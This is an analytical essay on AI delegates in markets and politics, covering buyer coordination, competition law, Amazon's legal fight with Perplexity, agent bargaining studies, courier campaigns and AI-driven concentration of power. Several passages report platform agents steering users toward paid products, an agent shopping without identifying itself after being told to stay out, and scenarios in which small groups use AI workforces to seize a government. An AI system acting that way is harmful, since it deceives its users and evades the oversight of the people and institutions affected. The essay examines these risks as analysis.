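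Buyers can pool information more easily than purchases. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) describes an experiment in which Consumer Reports and another organisation asked 437 volunteers to buy the same groceries through the delivery company Instacart. At one supermarket, a dozen eggs cost between 3.99 and 4.79 dollars depending on who was buying. Instacart ended its price tests within two weeks of the report on the experiment. Delegates could compare receipts in this way every day, although publishing the receipts could also help sellers collude.

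### What competition law allows

Competition law treats some groups more leniently than others, and these differences matter more as AI makes joint action easier. Four sellers that agree on a price are breaking the law almost everywhere. Several exemptions cover groups whose members have less individual power, but most protect sellers rather than buyers.

| Who acts together | United States | European Union |
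|---|---|---|
| Competing firms fix their selling price | Illegal | Illegal |
| Employees bargain over wages | Exempt | Outside the cartel rules |
| Farmers market their crops jointly | Exempt, with conditions | Partly exempt |
| Self-employed people without staff bargain over pay | Usually not exempt | Allowed in many cases |
| Businesses buy supplies jointly | Depends on the effects | Usually lawful if their market share is small |
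| Households buy jointly | No specific exemption | Outside the cartel rules |

Section 6 of the US Clayton Act (1914) protects labour unions and non-profit farm organisations from being treated as illegal combinations. The Capper-Volstead Act (1922) gives farmers broader protection. They can process and market their products through a cooperative if it operates for its members' benefit, does at least half of its business with them, and either gives each member one vote or limits dividends to 8 percent a year. The Secretary of Agriculture can act against a cooperative that raises prices too far. The Act covers selling crops, so a cooperative that buys fertiliser has to rely on the ordinary antitrust rules.

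Self-employed people can fall between these exemptions. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against about 100 lawyers in Washington, DC, who had refused to take court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines are more generous to people who work for themselves without employees. Those in a position similar to employees can bargain collectively, including people who earn at least half of their work income from one client or who work through a digital labour platform. The Commission also says it won't act against others who bargain collectively with a much stronger client, such as one with at least ten staff or annual turnover above 2 million euros.

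The rules for buyers depend on whether they actually buy together. If competing firms secretly agree on the most they will each pay a supplier, they form a *buyer cartel*. The US Supreme Court applied cartel law to such an agreement in 1948, when sugar refiners had fixed the price they paid beet growers. In 1985 it was much more favourable to a cooperative through which office-supply shops bought stock, since joint buying can reduce costs and help small shops compete. European guidelines from 2023 make a similar distinction. Under them, joint purchasing is unlikely to cause concern if the members' combined share is no more than 15 percent of both the market where they buy and the market where they sell.

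American businesses have less guidance on collaboration than they used to. Under guidelines from 2000, the FTC and the Justice Department, which enforce competition law, generally did not challenge collaborations whose participants had a combined market share of 20 percent or less. The agencies have withdrawn those guidelines, along with separate guidance that protected some joint purchasing by hospitals, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. In February 2026, the FTC asked what should replace them and whether new guidance should cover algorithmic pricing and data sharing. The two agencies were still working on new guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

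Interested groups want different things from the new rules. The International Center for Law & Economics recommends bringing back the 20 percent limit (*ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations*). The American Antitrust Institute wants separate rules for purchasing groups, with as much weight given to the groups' power over suppliers as to their effect on customers (*AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ*).

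### Whether buyers' delegates could lawfully bargain together

If the 40,000 buyers are all households, they could probably let their delegates bargain together under European Union cartel rules. Those rules apply to *undertakings*, meaning anyone engaged in economic activity, which excludes people who buy for their own use. The clinic with 34 subscriptions and the hospital chain are undertakings, so a group that included them would need more care.

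American law has no such general exclusion, but a court would probably judge an open group of households by its effects, and a group that only undid an overcharge would be hard to object to. If the authorities brought back the 20 percent limit and applied it to such a group, up to 8,000 of the 40,000 buyers could join with little legal risk. The European limit for businesses would allow 6,000. Either group would be big enough to tempt a seller in the earlier example. The opt-out system in Illinois produced much larger groups, but a state law authorised the towns to form them.

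Using an AI agent doesn't make an illegal agreement legal. Linklaters' *Agentic AI* says that competition rules apply whether a person or an agent makes the decision, and Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the Justice Department takes the same view. If two companies that run shopping agents agreed on a maximum price their agents would pay, they could be in the same position as the sugar refiners.

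The law is least certain when many people independently choose the same agent. Agranat and Gal imagine one that represents 25 percent of a retailer's customers. The retailer might have to give in to its demands, yet 25 percent is well below the share at which rules against monopolies usually apply. The users also haven't clearly agreed to anything, since each may have picked the agent only because it got the best prices. This uncertainty could let buyers build up power they have never had. But it also applies when many sellers choose the same pricing agent, at least until they share confidential data through it, as the landlords did with RealPage.

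A single agent representing all 40,000 buyers could also demand a price below the competitive level, and suppliers might respond by cutting quality or leaving the market. An agent told to get the lowest possible price has no reason to stop bargaining once the overcharge is gone.

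## Platform markets, access and unequal delegates

A buyers' delegate can threaten to switch sellers only if it has access to the market where they sell. Companies such as Amazon, eBay and Uber run these markets as *platforms*, on which other people buy, sell or work. A platform sets the rules, sees every transaction and decides who may enter. Its users are dispersed principals, while the platform is a single principal, the most concentrated kind possible, so it has no other members to persuade to share costs or stick to a plan.

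Suppose the four sellers reach all 40,000 buyers through one platform, which earns 5 dollars a month from each buyer: 4 dollars in commission and 1 dollar from advertising. If every buyer used a delegate that ignored the adverts, the platform would lose 480,000 dollars a year, so it would be willing to spend 200,000 dollars on keeping delegates out. If the delegates would have saved each buyer 2 dollars a month, the ban costs the buyers 960,000 dollars a year, twice the advertising revenue it protects. But each buyer loses only 24 dollars a year, so none would pay to fight the ban.

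Buyers could respond to blocking by leaving the platform. A platform that admits delegates keeps 4 dollars a month from each user. If it blocks them, it keeps 5 dollars from each user who goes back to shopping by hand and nothing from those who leave. Blocking pays as long as fewer than a fifth of the delegates' users leave. If 8,000 buyers shared one delegate, 1,600 of them would have to leave to cancel the platform's gain, and each would be giving up a convenient shop for the sake of the rest. A shared delegate is also easier to block, because one rule can stop all 8,000 buyers from using it.

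On this reasoning, shops with loyal customers should be the most willing to block AI shopping agents. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, reports that Amazon banned Meta's AI assistant Muse, while Shopify, whose software runs other businesses' online shops, welcomed it.

### Amazon against Perplexity and Meta

In 2025 the AI start-up Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can find and order products on a shopping site. Amazon had already told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. The assistant shopped there anyway, without a user-agent string (a line of identifying text) that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

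Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling. In March 2026 a federal judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended that order and then lifted it on August 4.

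The main question in the appeal was whether the shopper or Perplexity was accessing Amazon's store. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, explained that Comet runs on the shopper's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but those servers don't communicate directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that the shopper accesses Amazon with the help of a tool, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the hacking laws. It worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and thought a ban would reduce consumer choice.

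The ruling falls well short of a right to shop through an AI delegate. The court limited its decision to the hacking laws and the facts before it, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. It also left open whether a company with more control over its agent would count as entering Amazon's computers, so it might rule differently on an agent that browsed from its vendor's own servers.

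The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon then turned to contract law. It began blocking Muse on September 20 and the next day filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a popup saying that unauthorised agents violated the store's Conditions of Use. Contract law suits a platform well because every customer has accepted its terms and no single customer can negotiate them.

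Shoppers owe their success so far to Perplexity, which had enough at stake to pay for a defence on its own, much as the hospital chain would have funded the buyers' campaign. People who use similar tools benefit without contributing. But Perplexity is defending its own product and could settle on terms that help only itself, such as a licence for Comet.

### Other reasons to keep agents out

Some reasons for blocking agents have little to do with advertising. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says its agent can use passwords and payment details without seeing them. A shop has a legitimate interest in knowing whether software is placing an order, especially if the shop has to handle refunds for the software's mistakes.

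Delegates can also harm other shoppers. The RealReal, which sells second-hand luxury goods, lets customers hold an item for 20 minutes by adding it to their cart. Yildirim (2026), in *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents*, reports that journalists used Muse agents to keep items on hold for hours, and that The RealReal then made it harder for agents to log in, fill carts and check out. If every delegate held anything its owner might want, nobody could buy much, so a platform that restricts delegates may sometimes be solving a collective action problem among its users.

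But blocks can reach further than that reason justifies. EBay's user agreement already prohibited agents from placing orders without human review. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) describes a user whose agent only compiled a daily list of watches for sale. After several weeks, the agent could no longer retrieve eBay's listings, although access was inconsistent in mid-November. An agent that only reads prices places no orders and holds no stock, but it makes comparison easier.

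Amazon also has its own agent, Buy for Me, which lets Amazon customers buy from other retailers' sites. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) reports that the related Shop Direct programme lists more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and that tens of millions of these products are eligible for Buy for Me. Some retailers told The Information that they suspected Amazon of copying their listings with bots and sometimes showing shoppers out-of-date details. Amazon says that retailers can opt out at any time.

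Amazon's spokesperson argued that shopping apps should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". An opt-out respects those decisions, but each of 400,000 merchants has to notice the listing and object separately. Amazon only had to ask Meta to remove one store, and when Meta declined, Amazon could block the agent itself.

### Platform agents and advocate agents

A delegate that has access to every shop may still serve someone other than its user. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of agent by who controls them. A *platform agent* belongs to a company that runs a platform, or hopes to, and serves that company's interests. An *advocate agent* ("agent advocate" in the paper) answers only to its user. It might run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user can see and control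 what it does with their data.

Kapoor and colleagues classify intermediaries by whether they represent one side or go back and forth between both, whose interests they advance, and how far they determine what the two sides can do. A lawyer represents one client and should advance that client's interests. A platform goes between buyers and sellers, takes something from both, and shapes their dealings. EBay, for example, stops users from exchanging contact details that would let them trade elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a platform would have less room to arrange the market in its favour if each side had its own representative, although buyers and sellers would still need some service to find each other.

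Platforms could strengthen their position by supplying their users' AI agents. Today's targeted advertising works on averages, and most people ignore most adverts. An agent that had handled someone's email, shopping and travel for years would know that person well enough to influence individual decisions. It could favour the platform's own products, or those of sellers who paid for placement, and users would be less likely to notice once they had stopped checking its choices. Switching to another platform would also become harder, because a new agent would have to learn the user's preferences from scratch.

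Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to win by default, since platform companies already have the users, the data and billions invested in AI. They propose three remedies:

- **Independent models:** The public would get broad access to computing power and to capable AI models that platforms don't own.
- **Open standards:** Agents from different developers could work with different services, under common safety rules.
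- **Market regulation:** Platforms could not shut out competing agents.

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows why free, capable models and open standards might not be enough. Such a model is of limited use if a platform blocks it. Open standards could answer some of Amazon's objections by giving agents a safe way to log in and identify themselves. But identification was central to the dispute, because an agent that identifies itself is easier to block as well as easier to trust. Standards therefore help advocate agents most if regulation also limits the reasons for which a platform can refuse them.

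The agents Amazon now blocks aren't clearly advocates for shoppers, either. Muse belongs to Meta, itself a platform company, and Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity. Forcing Amazon to admit these agents might give shoppers more intermediaries to choose from without giving them one that works only for them.

Buying an advocate agent should be easier than keeping markets open to it, because a user can buy one alone, while the standards, court cases and legislation that would keep markets open are collective goods.

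### How accurate advice can leave a buyer worse off

Guo and colleagues model how prices change when people shop with AI. Three firms, A, B and C, sell high-, middle- and low-quality versions of a product. A platform hosts two of the firms and earns commission on their sales. Without AI, shoppers compare only those two firms' products, but AI gives them access to all three. In one version of the model, an AI assistant recommends the two best products for the shopper, who then chooses between them. In the other, an AI agent picks the best product and the shopper only approves the purchase.

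The shoppers are prone to *salience distortion*, meaning they give too much weight to whichever feature stands out in a comparison. Suppose the platform hosts A and C. The numbers in the table, all in dollars, are invented to show the mechanism.

| Product | Worth to this shopper | Price without AI | Price with assistant | True gain without AI | True gain with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
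| A | 100 | 40 | 36 | 60 | 64 |
| B | 85 | Not shown | 26 | – | 59 |
| C | 30 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 18 |

Without AI, the shopper compares A with C. A costs about 2.7 times as much but is worth 3.3 times as much, so quality stands out, and the shopper buys A for a gain of 60 dollars. The assistant then recommends A first and B second. A costs 38 percent more than B but is worth only 18 percent more, so price stands out. If that leads the shopper to count quality at half its worth, A seems to offer a gain of 14 dollars and B 16.50. The shopper buys B and gains 59 dollars, 1 dollar less than before, even though A has become cheaper and the advice was accurate.

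In the model, some shoppers can lose this way even when shoppers as a whole gain. Those who lose have little reason to complain, because they paid less and followed good advice. An agent that chose A directly would avoid the mistake, but firms would set different, possibly higher, prices for such agents.

Access to more products doesn't always strengthen price competition. A shopping assistant may show product B next to product A to people who care a lot about quality, and next to product C to people who care less, but B has one price for everyone. If 100 shoppers in the first group would pay 30 dollars and 60 in the second would pay 18, B's seller earns 3,000 dollars by charging 30 and 2,880 by charging 18, so it charges 30 and loses the second group. Guo and colleagues find that when the platform hosts A and B, the assistant can raise the prices of both.

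Their results also suggest another motive for blocking. In the model, the platform can't keep AI agents out, and it usually does best by hosting A and B and letting an agent choose. But it may still earn less than it would with no AI, because some sales go to the product it doesn't host. A platform in that position would prefer to block agents if it could. Blocking could help or hurt buyers, because the AI design the platform prefers can leave them better or worse off than no AI.

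The agents in this model know exactly what each shopper wants and, unlike real agents, have no weaknesses of their own. In a 2025 experiment, Amine Allouah and colleagues had AI models shop in a mock online store while varying the position, price and labelling of the products. The models favoured products in the top row and those the platform endorsed, and small changes to a product description could win a seller substantial market share. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* simulations, also from 2025, agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so a quick reply helped a business far more than better quality did.

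Weaknesses like these favour concentrated principals. A seller has to discover only once what wording sways a popular agent, and can then use it on everyone who has that agent, because the same wording is likely to work on every copy. A platform can do more, since it also controls the ranking and the endorsements. Each buyer loses too little to make investigating worthwhile. The agent's developer could correct the flaw for all of them, if the developer works for its users rather than for the sellers.

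### Why some delegates win more

Sharp and colleagues divide inequality between users of AI agents into three parts. *Availability* is whether someone has a working agent at all, which requires more than access to a language model. *Quality* covers intelligence, speed, reliability, disposition and the tools an agent can use. *Quantity* is the number of agents someone can run. These advantages compound, so a firm with many good agents may be much further ahead than any one advantage would put it.

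A platform's access rules affect both whether people can use an AI agent and how well it works for them. Two buyers with the same agent don't have equal delegates if a shop shows live prices to one buyer's agent and blocks the other's. Sharp and colleagues describe cloud providers, banks and software platforms as potential gatekeepers for this reason.

The clearest evidence about delegate quality comes from individual deals. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the larger Claude model got better prices. But in the simulated supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the smaller GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share of the joint profit only from 37.9 to 35.2 percent when GPT-5.2 was the seller. The problem was more serious in the weakest tier of models, where one side accepted a contract that lost it money in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with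 0.6 percent for middle-tier models and none for the best.

Results differed more between vendors than between model sizes. When models negotiated against copies of themselves, buyers took an average of 40 percent of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen, leaving Qwen sellers with 30 percent. Against other vendors' best models, Qwen's best model kept only 27 percent of the profit when selling, while Google's kept 48 percent.

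Instructions mattered even more. The researchers told the agents how patient each side was, and those settings explained 90 percent of the variation the experiment produced in how agents split the profit. A firm can choose how patient to make its agent, whatever delay actually costs the firm. Small buyers can change this instruction too, but the best setting depends on the model and on whether it is buying or selling, and finding it takes practice.

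A large seller gets that practice much faster. Suppose prices vary from deal to deal with a standard deviation of 10 dollars, and one setting is worth an extra dollar per deal. A negotiator needs about 1,600 deals with each setting to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A seller with 10,000 customers could run the test in a month, while a buyer who negotiated once a month would need about 267 years. The 40,000 buyers could learn as quickly as the seller if their delegates pooled results. This gives a platform another reason to worry about a widely used agent.

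### When a delegate helps people without one

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Choose Your Agent*. In their experiment, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three over nine turns. Each person privately knew what each colour was worth to them. On every turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two decided whether to accept.

Such trades can make both sides richer. Suppose a red chip is worth 10 cents to one player and 30 to another, while a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If the first player trades 7 red chips for 3 green ones, the first gains 80 cents and the second gains 60. But people often fail to spot these opportunities.

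Each participant played three games, each with a different kind of AI help based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An Advisor suggested moves, a Coach commented on the player's own ideas, and a Delegate acted alone. Players could ignore the help on any turn. More people preferred the Advisor (44 percent) than the Delegate (19 percent), but only access to the Delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains. The AI's proposals were better than people's in all three games, but players with an Advisor or a Coach changed or rejected many of them and went back to trading as people usually do.

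Players who didn't use the Delegate gained 21.6 percent more when others used it, because the delegates made offers that were good for both sides. The evidence that delegating helped the people who did it was weaker.

This is consistent with the studies in which stronger agents got better terms. An agent can find a deal worth $10 and take $7, leaving the other side with $3 it would otherwise have missed. The gain to outsiders comes from trades that people had overlooked, whereas the overcharge is only a transfer, in which each dollar a buyer saves is a dollar a seller loses. All three players in a group also had access to the same AI, while a platform may have a much better agent than its users. The result is most relevant to markets where people often miss good matches, such as trading second-hand goods or swapping work shifts.

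### Drivers and couriers

Platform workers deal with a single principal that sets their pay, sees every job they refuse and can stop offering them work. They have still managed to act together without AI delegates.

In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together shortly before flights landed. The apps registered a shortage of drivers and added a surcharge, sometimes well over 10 dollars, which the drivers logged back on to collect. In *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020) looked for the same tactic in price data from 137 locations around the world and found patterns consistent with it at some of them. When researchers described similar log-offs in London and New York in 2017, Uber said it didn't permit the practice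 and had technical safeguards against it.

The airport was an unusually favourable setting for coordination. The drivers waited in the same place, needed to stay offline for only a few minutes, and were rewarded at once. Citywide strikes have none of these advantages. In May 2019, just before Uber went public, drivers in several countries logged off for between two hours and a day, but riders in most cities could still get a car.

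In 2019, couriers for DoorDash, an American food-delivery platform, began a campaign called #DeclineNow, which urged couriers to refuse any order that paid less than 7 dollars. DoorDash offers a refused order to other couriers, often for slightly more money, so widespread refusals should raise pay. The campaign's Facebook group had about 40,000 members by 2021, but membership doesn't show how many kept declining orders when work was scarce.

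In *Decline Now*, Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) model the couriers' campaign to refuse low-paying orders. They find that couriers gain on average, but that taking part pays only when there aren't too many couriers. As a simplified example, suppose 9 orders each pay 4 dollars at first and 7 after enough refusals. If 10 couriers all hold out, each has a 90 percent chance of an order and expects 6.30 dollars, so nobody wants to accept 4. With 20 couriers, the chance falls to 45 percent and the expected pay to 3.15 dollars, so each would rather take 4 dollars immediately, even though holding out together would raise their total pay from 36 dollars to 63.

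Sigg and colleagues suggest that couriers work in shifts. Two shifts of 10 would restore the favourable odds, but half the couriers would have to stay offline while the others worked. The platform can also reward couriers who don't join in. DoorDash gave privileges to couriers who accepted at least 70 percent of the orders they were offered and met other conditions, so each participant risked losing those privileges by declining orders.

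Legislation has produced longer-lasting gains, though platforms have adapted to it too. New York City introduced minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers in 2019, under a formula that made idle drivers expensive for the companies. Lyft and then Uber responded by stopping some drivers from logging on when demand was low. Drivers who could work earned the higher rate, while others lost hours.

AI delegates could improve on a Facebook group by applying the 7-dollar rule to every order, arranging shifts and telling couriers whether enough others were still taking part. But they would have to work through the platform's app. In 2021 a start-up called Para showed DoorDash couriers the full value of an order, including the tip, before they accepted it. A delegate would need this information to decide which orders to decline, but DoorDash objected to Para's tool and cut off the data it relied on.

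## From coordination advantage to concentrated power

A company that wins many disputes like DoorDash's with Para has more money to spend on winning the next ones, so small advantages might eventually add up to lasting power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Kulveit co-wrote, describes an extreme version of this process, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI systems take over the work that made people necessary. One of its suggested remedies is to develop AI delegates that represent people faithfully. Kulveit later argued that such delegates would help but not solve the problem.

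### Kulveit's argument, step by step

Kulveit starts by imagining that individuals hold 60 percent of the world's power to pursue goals, corporations 20 percent and states 20 percent. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why giving everyone better delegates may not protect individuals. If delegates made individuals twice as effective and corporations and states four times as effective, individuals' share would fall to about 43 percent, even though each person could do more than before.

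The argument begins with the claim that corporations and states will also have AI delegates. There is little doubt about this, since retailers and platforms already use them.

Kulveit also expects the delegates of concentrated principals to have more computing power. Someone who sues a large company today may face better lawyers, but those lawyers are still human and can be outwitted. Kulveit doubts that a cheap AI model could do the same against one running on a far bigger budget.

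The evidence for this is thin. The bargaining studies described earlier gave mixed results, and Kulveit concedes that the point isn't clear without a theory of how unequal thinking power affects negotiations. His research group, ACS, tried to study the question experimentally but cut the work back for lack of funding. A company also has no obvious reason to outspend a customer on a single dispute, since in our example the seller gains only the 60 dollars a year that each buyer loses. The seller's budget matters mainly when the seller can reuse one bargaining strategy on thousands of customers, so its advantage should be largest in standardised deals and smallest in one-off disputes.

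Kulveit argues that corporations would keep an advantage even if everyone's delegates were equally capable, because corporate delegates could share information and strategy while individuals' delegates would face a collective action problem.

Sharing information needn't be a lasting advantage, because buyers' delegates can pool receipts and bargaining results too. A corporation's delegates also may not share one goal. A delegate told to maximise sales would offer discounts that one told to protect profit margins would refuse, just as human sales and finance departments disagree. Even delegates with the same goal can work together badly. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, cite studies in which teams of AI agents often failed to beat a single good agent. They add that even machines can't write contracts that cover every contingency, so somebody still needs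 the right to decide what to do when something unforeseen happens.

A corporation does have authority over its delegates. If two of them clash, a manager can rewrite the instructions of both, but nobody can rewrite the instructions of 40,000 buyers' delegates without the buyers' consent. That authority doesn't extend to other companies, though. The four sellers' delegates have four owners, each of which would profit from undercutting the others. Kulveit's argument is therefore a better explanation of why one large company might out-organise its customers than of why four companies would act as one.

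### How an advantage could build on itself

Suppose the four sellers use their delegates to restore the full overcharge. To turn this into lasting power, they would have to spend the extra income on better delegates or on lobbying, and the lobbying would have to produce favourable rules. Those rules would have to bring in enough further income to keep the process going.

Estimates of what RealPage's software cost renters suggest that coordination can raise income, but it is less clear that higher income leads to more lobbying. OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying to 2.22 million dollars in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to 3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying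 as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent 5.9 million in the third quarter. These are small sums for such companies, so income probably isn't what limits their lobbying. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) notes that the third-quarter rise came as the industry faced the prospect of tighter regulation, which suggests that companies lobby more when they have more to lose.

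There is some evidence that money and organisation influence rules. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a 2014 study by Gilens and Page, which found that US policy followed the preferences of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show how much influence a dollar of lobbying buys.

The size of that return determines whether the gains level off or keep growing. Suppose that whenever the sellers' yearly income rises, they spend a tenth of the increase on lobbying for another favourable rule. If each dollar of lobbying brings in 2.50 dollars a year, the original gain of 2.4 million leads to further gains of 600,000, 150,000, and so on, and the total levels off at 3.2 million. Each gain would exceed the one before only if a dollar of lobbying brought in more than 10 dollars a year. So even if every step in the process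 happens, runaway growth remains a conjecture until somebody estimates the return.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes another way governments could come to favour the winners. Governments now need their citizens' work and taxes, which gives them a reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. The paper compares a state run largely by AI to a rentier state, which lives off income such as oil revenue and can ignore its people. Strikes and protests would put much less pressure on a state that no longer depended on the people taking part.

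People might also lose influence while still doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of people and AI assistants could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' output reflected human values less well. These are forecasts rather than findings. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts and points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress.

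### A route that needs no collusion

AI could also concentrate power by making it more efficient to run a large organisation from the centre. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because people on the spot hold much of the knowledge an economy needs and can't easily pass it on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this objection by turning local know-how into data that headquarters can use and by letting headquarters process far more data at once.

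Their model applies to a café chain, for example. A manager who owns her café has a strong reason to learn local tastes, because she could still profit from that knowledge if she fell out with headquarters. Central ownership weakens her incentive but lets headquarters coordinate the cafés.

Two numbers describe this trade-off. The first, *λ*, is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters directs the cafés together. The second, *α*, is the fraction of the value of a manager's extra effort that she could realise without headquarters. If there are *N* similar cafés and headquarters can process information about *K* of them, central ownership is certain to be more efficient when

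*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés, *λ* = 1.5 and *α* = 0.2, the right-hand side is 2.41 if headquarters can handle 50 cafés, so the condition fails. If AI lets headquarters handle 81, the right-hand side falls to 1.49 and central ownership is better. But if managers' knowledge can't be transferred, local ownership is always better in the model.

The same reasoning could apply to the four sellers. If one company could run all four businesses more efficiently, a merger would remove the temptation to undercut each other, and no secret agreement would be needed. Competition authorities could still block the merger.

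However, the model assumes that local managers can't team up without headquarters. AI delegates might make such cooperation easier, for example by helping independent cafés plan and buy together while each manager keeps her own café. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI could also pass headquarters' knowledge to local managers, which would make independence more practical.

The historical evidence fits the prediction but doesn't isolate the effect of AI. The four largest US retailers' share of sales has grown from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. As early as the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to direct when each shop baked and handed out free samples. Other studies link rising concentration to heavy spending on information technology, but most of the change came before today's AI.

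### Extreme power concentration

*Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, considers a much larger change, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. Large projects have always needed many willing people; the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. A small group with a huge AI workforce could do without them, and might use its AI workers to seize control of a government or become rich enough to bypass one.

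80,000 Hours argues that people might fail to resist a concentration of power, even if almost everyone would lose from it, including most people who are powerful today, because they might not understand what was happening in time. Companies could keep their most capable systems secret, events could move too fast for most people to follow, and AI advisers could favour the companies that built them. Powerful groups could also run persuasion campaigns tailored to individual members of Congress. 80,000 Hours considers this the least studied part of its argument and is unsure how well such persuasion would work.

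Even people who understand the danger may not resist, because resistance is a collective good. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the leader of Dahomey, now Benin. 80,000 Hours cites the argument that coups like this succeed when plotters stop everyone else from coordinating. Troops who oppose a coup may stand aside if they don't expect others to join them. Conditional promises could help too, since nobody would have to act alone.

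Such small coups happened in countries with fragile institutions, and 80,000 Hours notes that mature democracies almost never have them. Its scenarios depend on AI changing that. It also calls its economic routes to extreme concentration of power quite speculative.

### Rivals and voters

Powerful people have a lot to lose if a rival takes all the power, so they have more reason than ordinary citizens to fund resistance themselves. AI companies and their investors already fund opposing groups in American politics. The best-funded political network, Leading the Future, wants lighter regulation and had $31.5 million at the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety, received $20 million from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in June that groups favouring innovation had spent $22 million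 on the year's elections and groups favouring safety had spent nearly $28 million.

However, rivalry protects the public only where the rivals' interests differ. The four sellers compete for the same customers, but they all want the high price.

Elections offer a different kind of protection because each person gets one vote, regardless of how much they have at stake. The four sellers can't outvote 40,000 buyers, even if they spend more. The state also runs the election, so voters don't have to organise it themselves.

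The November 2026 midterms showed that big spenders can lose. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections) lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that public anger about data centres also helped Democrats win Congress.

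These results don't prove that the money had no effect, since many Republicans might have lost anyway in a year when Democrats won Congress. The general election was also a small part of AI groups' spending. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs changed tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to a summary of The Intercept's analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The two main networks had spent $21.3 million on a single New York primary, where Alex Bores, who wrote a state AI regulation bill, lost.

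Votes probably restrain companies most on issues that people notice, such as a data centre near their homes. They restrain companies less on technical rules that few voters will hear of, such as a rule about the data that pricing software may use.

### Cheap political representation

AI delegates could make it easier for people to take part in politics between elections. Peixoto (2025), in *The Algorithmic Hand*, imagines software that tells supporters when their help would matter most. It might predict, for example, that 5,000 more calls to legislators would raise an amendment's chance of passing from 32 to 47 percent. If that amendment would save each buyer 60 dollars, one call would be worth about 0.18 cents to the person making it. Few people would make a call for that amount, but a call made by a delegate might cost less.

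However, legislators would probably pay less attention to calls that take no effort, and the sellers' delegates could make just as many. Peixoto also cautions that no such system exists at scale and that better-funded opponents would probably deploy one first. He worries that people who act only when software prompts them won't build the skills and relationships that keep a movement going.

There has been more progress on representing people's views. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys describe Habermolt, a public platform on which AI agents interview their users and then deliberate on their behalf. The agents propose and rank statements that the group might accept, and the top-ranked statement wins. Users can later correct what their agents said, and the platform recalculates the result.

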